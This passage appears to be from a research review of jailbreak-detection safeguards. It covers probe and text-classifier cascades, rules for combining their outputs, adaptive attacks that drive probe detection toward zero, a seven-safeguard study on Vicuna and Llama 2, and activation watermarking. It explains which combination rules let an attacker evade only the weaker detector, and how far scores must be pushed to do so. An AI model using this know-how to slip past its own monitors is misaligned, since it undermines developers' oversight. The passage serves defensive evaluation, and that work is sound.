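*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, tested a similar combination in June 2025. The task was to recognise high-stakes conversations (such as requests for medical advice), most of which are not jailbreaks. The probe used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The text classifiers were language models of the same size or smaller, some fine-tuned for the task and others only given instructions.

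The cascade ranks all conversations by the probe's score and sends those closest to the median to the text classifier. It averages the two scores for these conversations and keeps the probe's score for the rest. McKenzie and colleagues used the median because the probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't reliably mark the most uncertain cases.

With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the text classifier, the cascade matched that classifier's AUROC while running it on only 40% of conversations, which cut compute by a factor of 2.5. Across the stronger text classifiers, the cascade typically gave the same performance with a third to a half of the compute. The exception was the best text classifier, Llama 3.3 70B with instructions, which was as accurate alone as in the cascade, though the cascade came close with much less compute.

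A fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B did worse than the probe, but the two together did better than either alone. McKenzie and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of detector make different mistakes. Karne found that combining detectors did not help for most pairs in which one was much weaker. However, Karne counted misses at a 1% false-alarm rate, while McKenzie and colleagues used AUROC, which also depends on performance at much higher false-alarm rates.

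At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where false alarms affect users directly. They recommend using the probe as a first filter, with a threshold that allows false alarms on 20% to 40% of conversations. That rate would be far too high for Anthropic's system, which keeps costs down by escalating only 5.5%.

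Escalating the cases nearest the median also wouldn't work for jailbreaks in ordinary traffic. Half the conversations in the study's test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. If one exchange in 10,000 is a jailbreak, the median exchange is harmless, and the 10% of traffic nearest it would contain hardly any of the suspicious cases, which lie near the top of the ranking. Anthropic's fixed escalation threshold avoids this problem, and the system can apply it to each exchange as it happens, without ranking a whole batch.

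### What developers use now

Anthropic has since extended its design to cyberattacks. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything it flags to a language model trained as a classifier. That model decides whether to block the conversation "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". The card doesn't give the weights assigned to the two verdicts. Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers and put extra emphasis on long tasks that Claude carries out with tools, because these could allow large-scale abuse.

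The card's summary of protections against chemical and biological weapons lists real-time classifiers but doesn't describe their design. Anthropic used the same chemical and biological protections for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) mentions additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

The company also reduces unwanted refusals related to cyberattacks by changing what the detectors are meant to block. It trained the classifier for Claude Fable 5 to block searches for software vulnerabilities, but it allows Claude Opus 5 to look for them in source code because programmers need to do this to secure their own code. The company still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. Security professionals can apply for an exemption from some of the blocks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's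 *Claude Opus 5*, the safety classifiers interrupted 5% of the tasks in the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%. A policy change can therefore affect refusals far more than a small improvement in either detector.

Outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 Security & Safety* (Pignati, 2026), an article for a company that sells competing safeguards, summarises the results reported in the system card. One team completed a single task in about 100 hours, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. Two other groups failed on the example tasks they tried. These tests covered the safeguards as a whole, so they don't measure the probe's contribution.

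*GateWatch* (2026), a paper on monitoring models with less compute, cites two developers, Google and Anthropic, for work on probes in user-facing products. OpenAI has described a cascade with a different first stage. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 began with a fast classifier that checked whether a conversation was about biology. If it was, a classifier that used more compute then judged it. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a jailbreak, but a topic filter sends every harmless conversation about biology to the second stage, which then has more conversations to judge.

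## How the combination holds up against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and optimises prompts to get past it. When a system uses two detectors, the rule for combining their outputs determines which of them the attacker has to evade.

### The attacker's task under each rule

Under the agreement rule, an attacker needs to fool only one detector and can pick the easier one, whereas under the either-flags rule a single prompt has to get past both.

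If the text detector catches a share *c*₁ of the attacker's prompts and the probe catches a share *c*₂, the agreement rule catches at most the smaller of the two shares, and the either-flags rule catches at least the larger. These bounds hold however much the detectors' misses overlap.

The attack optimised against a probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* shows how much results can differ between the two rules. The attack used prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Prompt injections are instructions meant to override the developer's. The attacker had full access to a small model, Qwen3 4B, and each detector had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

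| | Caught before the attack | Caught after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |
| Agreement rule | 62.5% | 7.5% to 47.5% |
| Either-flags rule | 100% | 60% to 100% |

The attacker made no attempt to fool the text classifier. They wouldn't need to under the agreement rule, because it requires both detectors to flag and evading the probe is enough. An attacker facing the either-flags rule would optimise against the classifier as well, so the last row probably overstates how well that rule holds up.

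The agreement rule makes each detector harder to fool because it allows lower thresholds at the same overall false-alarm rate, but this doesn't protect against an attacker who can reduce one score as far as they like. Suppose the two detectors' scores on harmless exchanges are independent and normally distributed, and the system is allowed to refuse 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Each threshold is then 1.86 standard deviations above the harmless average under the agreement rule, and 3.29 under the either-flags rule. If a jailbreak initially scores 5 standard deviations above that average on both detectors, the attacker has to lower one score by 3.14 under the agreement rule, or both scores by 1.71 under the either-flags rule. Lowering both scores by the smaller amount may sometimes be easier.

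Averaging the logits has a similar weakness. Anthropic gives the probe's logit a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier's a weight of 0.45. With a refusal threshold of 2, an exchange that gets a logit of 6 from the text classifier is still allowed if the probe's logit is below (2 − 0.45 × 6)/0.55, or about −1.3. In Anthropic's cascade, the attacker wouldn't have to push the probe's logit that low, because the text classifier never runs if the probe's score stays below the escalation threshold.

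Attackers who optimise against a probe can evade it. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which detection fell from 100% to 0% while 90% of jailbreaks still worked. Optimising directly against a probe usually requires the protected model's activations, which customers of a commercial chat service can't obtain. This lack of access may help explain why paid red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's system.

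### Seven safeguards and two open models

Alotaibi and Ahmed's August 2026 study is the most detailed on adaptive attacks against a set of safeguards. They used two older open 7-billion-parameter models: Vicuna, which has little training to refuse, and Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. The attacks were meant to get the models to answer 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and optimised a separate prompt for each request. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment three times, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard. They set each adjustable threshold to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, and measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in topic. The table shows the results on Vicuna.

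| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the reply | 3% | 26% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies activations from halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies activations from an earlier layer | 75% | 15% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
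| Token statistic | Flags unusual tokens | 74% | 8% |
| Refusal instruction | Adds an instruction that encourages refusals | 75% | 39% |
| Altered copies | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 65% | 20% |

Only the guard model stopped most of the attacks. The altered copies helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. Some success rates are slightly above 74% because the attacks on each safeguard started from prompts already optimised against the unprotected model, which gave them more time to succeed.

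Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that asking whether safeguards "fail together" mixes up three questions. The first is whether the same requests are vulnerable when the attacker optimises against each safeguard separately. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. The third is how many attacks get through when the attacker optimises against all the safeguards running together.

A harmful request can be vulnerable under both safeguards even if no single prompt gets past both. Suppose an attacker gets the request past the guard model with one prompt and past the probe with another. If the probe flags the first prompt and the guard model flags the second, a system that blocks a prompt when either safeguard flags it would still block both. The joint-error identity therefore applies only to whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards.

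### Whether the same requests are vulnerable

To find out how much correlation to expect by default, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected Vicuna three times, with different random choices each time. The correlation (φ) between success in one run and success in another averaged 0.620 across the pairs of runs.

A correlation this high can arise just because attacks succeed more easily on some requests than on others. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on half the requests and 10% of the time on the rest. Two independent runs will both succeed on (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% of requests. If every request were equally easy, the figure would be 25%. The difference gives a φ of 0.64.

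A φ therefore suggests that two safeguards share a weakness only if it is clearly above 0.620. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and five pairs exceeded 0.620 by at most 0.026. The three values used to set the 0.620 baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so these differences are too small to suggest a shared weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated the effect of easy and hard requests with a statistical model:

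log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α_d + *u*ᵢ,

where *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, α_d depends on the safeguard *d*, and *u*ᵢ measures how easily the model can be made to answer request *i*. Differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance. If ease were the only thing the safeguards had in common, the model predicts an average φ of 0.487 for the 15 pairs, compared with the 0.585 they observed. In a separate calculation, adjusting for each request's success rate against the unprotected model reduced the average from 0.585 to 0.171.

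We can learn little from these results about whether the safeguards share weaknesses, because most of them hardly worked. Attacking a safeguard that blocks nothing is almost the same as attacking the unprotected model again, so we'd expect a φ near 0.620 whatever the safeguard's design.

The guard model blocked nearly everything, which left little room for its failures to correlate with the middle-layer probe's. With failure rates of 3% for the guard model and 73% for the probe, φ can't exceed about 0.11, so the average of 0.063 doesn't mean that they failed almost independently. In two of the three repeats φ was 0.102 and 0.107, close to that limit, so every request that got past the guard model had probably got past the probe too. In the third it was −0.021. Only about three requests got past the guard model in each repeat, so a single request could cause that difference.

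### When both detectors receive the same prompt

The middle-layer probe separated JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. It blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts optimised against it.

A lower threshold would not have solved this. On average, the optimised prompts scored 66.4 points lower than the plain requests, and even the highest-scoring one, at −10.5, was below the threshold of −5.2. The developer would have had to lower the threshold by more than five points to catch even one, and the probe already flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts at the existing threshold.

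Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the 800 final prompts from one repeat, 100 for each safeguard and 100 for the unprotected model. The guard model blocked 786 of them and the middle-layer probe blocked 30.

They did not test rules for combining this pair, but their results show roughly how well each rule would have worked. The table gives attack success rates, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

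| Attacker optimised against | No safeguard | Probe | Guard model | Agreement | Either flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 73% | 73% | 2% | 73% | 2% or less |
| Guard model | 78% | 77% | 3% | 77% to 78% | 3% or less |
| Neither | 76% | 75% | 1% | 75% to 76% | 1% or less |

Under the agreement rule, the pair would have been almost as weak as no safeguard, because the probe flagged so few attacks. Even prompts optimised only against the guard model would have got through. Under the either-flags rule, the pair would have been about as strong as the guard model alone.

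The figures for the either-flags rule may be too low, because the attacker never optimised against the guard model and the probe together. The figures for the agreement rule are more realistic, since an attacker facing that rule only has to beat the probe.

The 800 prompts also show that φ can be misleading when detectors don't flag anything. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked a single prompt, so both passed on the unprotected model's replies. This gave them a φ of 1.000 with each other, which would normally suggest that they share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts as a comparison.

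### Attacking the whole stack

For the third question, the attacker optimised against all seven safeguards running together. The stack used the either-flags rule, so a block by any one safeguard stopped an attempt. Attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone, so the other six safeguards added no measurable protection. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model, 57% of attempts succeeded against the remaining six, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone.

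They also tried to predict these results from tests of each safeguard alone, by counting the requests that had succeeded in every test. This gave 47% for the six-safeguard stack, well below the actual 57%. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, none of which included the guard model, and each pair was weaker than predicted. The two probes together, for example, let through 75% of attacks, compared with a predicted 67%.

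Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Chance probably explains much of it, though. Each run fails on some requests through bad luck, and a request that fails in any one run drops out of the prediction. If two runs against an unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a φ of 0.62, both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of them. That matches the prediction for the two probes, neither of which had blocked anything. The practical advice is the same either way: to find out how well a combination resists attack, a developer has to attack the combination.

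### A second attack and a stronger model

How well the guard model worked depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the Vicuna experiment with a different attack method, which typically tried 24 candidate prompts per request instead of 720. With so few tries, the new method succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model, compared with 74% for the first method. But it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the first method.

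About 80% of the attempts on the guard model failed, but so did 78% of the attempts with no safeguard, so the guard model made little measurable difference. This comparison may understate its benefit, because attacks on a safeguard could build on the earlier prompts. The middle-layer probe did no better than the guard model, with 79% of attempts failing.

Against the first attack, a pair that flags a prompt when either detector does would therefore have relied almost entirely on the guard model. Against the second, neither detector reduced attack success much on its own. We can't tell whether the pair would have done better, because Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't run both detectors on the same prompts from that attack.

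On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded 15% of the time without a safeguard and 1.3% against the guard model. None of the 300 attempts on the full stack succeeded. The baseline φ varied from 0.171 to 0.504 across pairs of runs, so the study can't show whether any two safeguards share weaknesses on this model.

The probe blocked many more prompts on Llama 2, 48 of 100 in one repeat, but most of those attacks would have failed anyway. These were the requests for which the attacker had found no prompt that evaded the probe, and the attack on the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of them. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with their detector. On the 800 shared prompts, the probe blocked 514 and still barely changed which attacks succeeded.

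These results don't carry over directly to a commercial system. The models were small and from 2023, the tests covered only single prompts, and the attacker could check every candidate attack against the probe. The offline experiment by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had the opposite limitation, because it used only attacks written before their probe and text classifier were paired.

### False refusals and the agreement rule

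The agreement rule is less useful when false alarms overlap, as they did among the seven safeguards on Vicuna. Sixty of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with an expected 81 if the safeguards had refused independently.

Vicuna seems to have caused more than half of this overlap. It refused eight of the harmless prompts without any safeguard, and the study counts those refusals against every safeguard. If the seven safeguards shared those eight refusals and were otherwise independent, together they would refuse about 68 different prompts. The difference between 68 and 60 better measures how much the safeguards themselves overlap.

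The middle-layer probe also appears to have flagged all eight prompts that Vicuna refused, because it blocked 26 harmless prompts and the total refused with the probe in place was also 26. This fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that some activation-based scores partly detect a coming refusal. Such false alarms don't add to the refusals users see, since the model would have refused those prompts anyway.

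The guard model and the middle-layer probe each had a false-refusal rate of 26%. The study doesn't report how many prompts they both flagged, so the agreement rule's false-alarm rate for this pair is unknown.

The full stack refused even more of the harmless prompts, 83 of 100, because combining the refusal instruction with the altered copies caused new refusals. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen because models tend to refuse them.

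### Overlap without an attacker

Detectors that work in different ways can share very few misses when nobody is trying to fool them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested detectors that check what software agents are about to do, using 560 actions that a detector should block. Rules that match text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. When two language models each missed 10.5%, 5.2% of the actions got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

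Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent detectors:

*n* = log *P* / log *g*,

where *P* is the share of harmful actions that every detector misses and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two language models were worth about 1.3 independent detectors, and the rules plus one language model about 2.1.

This supports combining detectors of different kinds, although Yang didn't test activation probes. It doesn't show how a combination would hold up under attack. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set from unfamiliar technical areas.

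### Making a probe harder to copy

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to design an internal detector that resists adaptive attacks. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, they first attacked an existing detector that compares a prompt's activations with a fixed direction associated with refusals. Its detection rate fell almost to zero, and on Vicuna, 90% of the attempts both escaped detection and drew a harmful answer. Their own detector tracks which harmless prompts have the most similar activations at each layer. It caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna, but the same team designed both the detector and the attack.

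In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) base their monitoring on a secret instead. Anyone can download a published guard model and test prompts on it privately until one gets through. If the protected model is also public, an attacker can train a probe on it that works much like the developer's. In both cases, the developer never learns about the failed attempts.

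Activation watermarking uses a detector that the attacker can't reproduce in this way. The developer uses a secret key to generate a random direction **w**, a list with one number for each of the model's activations at one layer. The developer then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards **w** when it writes a harmful reply and away from **w** when it writes a harmless one.

The detector measures how closely the activations **h**ₜ at token *t* line up with the secret direction:

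*c*ₜ = (**h**ₜ · **w**) / (‖**h**ₜ‖ ‖**w**‖).

This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The detector averages *c*ₜ over the reply, weighting later tokens more because harmful replies usually become more explicit as they go on. It flags the reply if the average is above a threshold.

For each token of a harmful training reply, from the point where the harm begins, the training loss is

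*D*ₜ − λ*r*ₜ*c*ₜ.

*D*ₜ measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, and keeps the model's behaviour from changing much. The weight *r*ₜ rises from 0 to 1 over the reply, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. For harmless replies, the minus sign becomes a plus.

An attacker who knows the whole method can fine-tune a copy of the model with a different key. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,000 activations, *c* between them is typically within about 0.016 of zero. A prompt that keeps the activations away from the attacker's direction therefore won't necessarily keep them away from the developer's.

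Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. They used one attack method twice, once without reference to any detector and once optimised against a stand-in for the real detector. The stand-in was a watermark with a different key for the watermark, a separately trained probe for the ordinary probe, and a smaller version of Qwen3Guard for both guard models. The table shows the share of harmful replies that escaped detection.

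| Detector | Attack ignored the detector | Attack optimised against a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The stand-in helped the attacker against the ordinary probe but not against the watermark. When Aremu and colleagues optimised prompts against one key and tested them with others, between 24% and 59% escaped detection, averaging 37%. Optimising against four keys at once didn't clearly help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates got past all four, and six of those 16 also got past a fifth key.

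The headline figure of 37% overstates the protection, however. An attacker who ignored the watermark escaped detection 68% of the time, so someone who knew about it would do better not to optimise against a stand-in. In its worse result, the watermark missed 68% of harmful replies, while the other detectors missed 88% to 93% in theirs. The watermark is still better, but by much less than the adaptive test alone suggests. The two columns also cover different sets of harmful replies, which may explain some of the drop from 68% to 37%.

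The watermark did best on two of the other three sets of non-adaptive attacks, missing 34% and 67% of harmful replies. On the remaining set it missed 46%, while the ordinary probe missed 33%. Fine-tuning also reduced the model's abilities slightly, lowering its score by 2.2 percentage points on a programming benchmark and by 1.7 on school mathematics problems, with smaller changes on five other benchmarks.

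The defence depends on the attacker never learning what the detector has flagged. Aremu and colleagues assume a detector that silently records violations for later review. A system that blocks replies reveals when it has flagged something, so an attacker could keep trying prompts and learn from the results. The researchers make no claims about attackers who get this feedback.

Nobody appears to have tested a watermark together with a text detector. Under the agreement rule, the watermark would add little security, because an attacker could ignore the secret key and optimise against the text detector alone, perhaps using a downloaded copy. Under the either-flags rule, the attacker would have to get past the watermark too. For the combination to help, the two would also need to make different mistakes. Aremu and colleagues used a version of Qwen3Guard to mark where each harmful training reply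 became harmful, so a watermark trained this way may share some of that guard model's errors.
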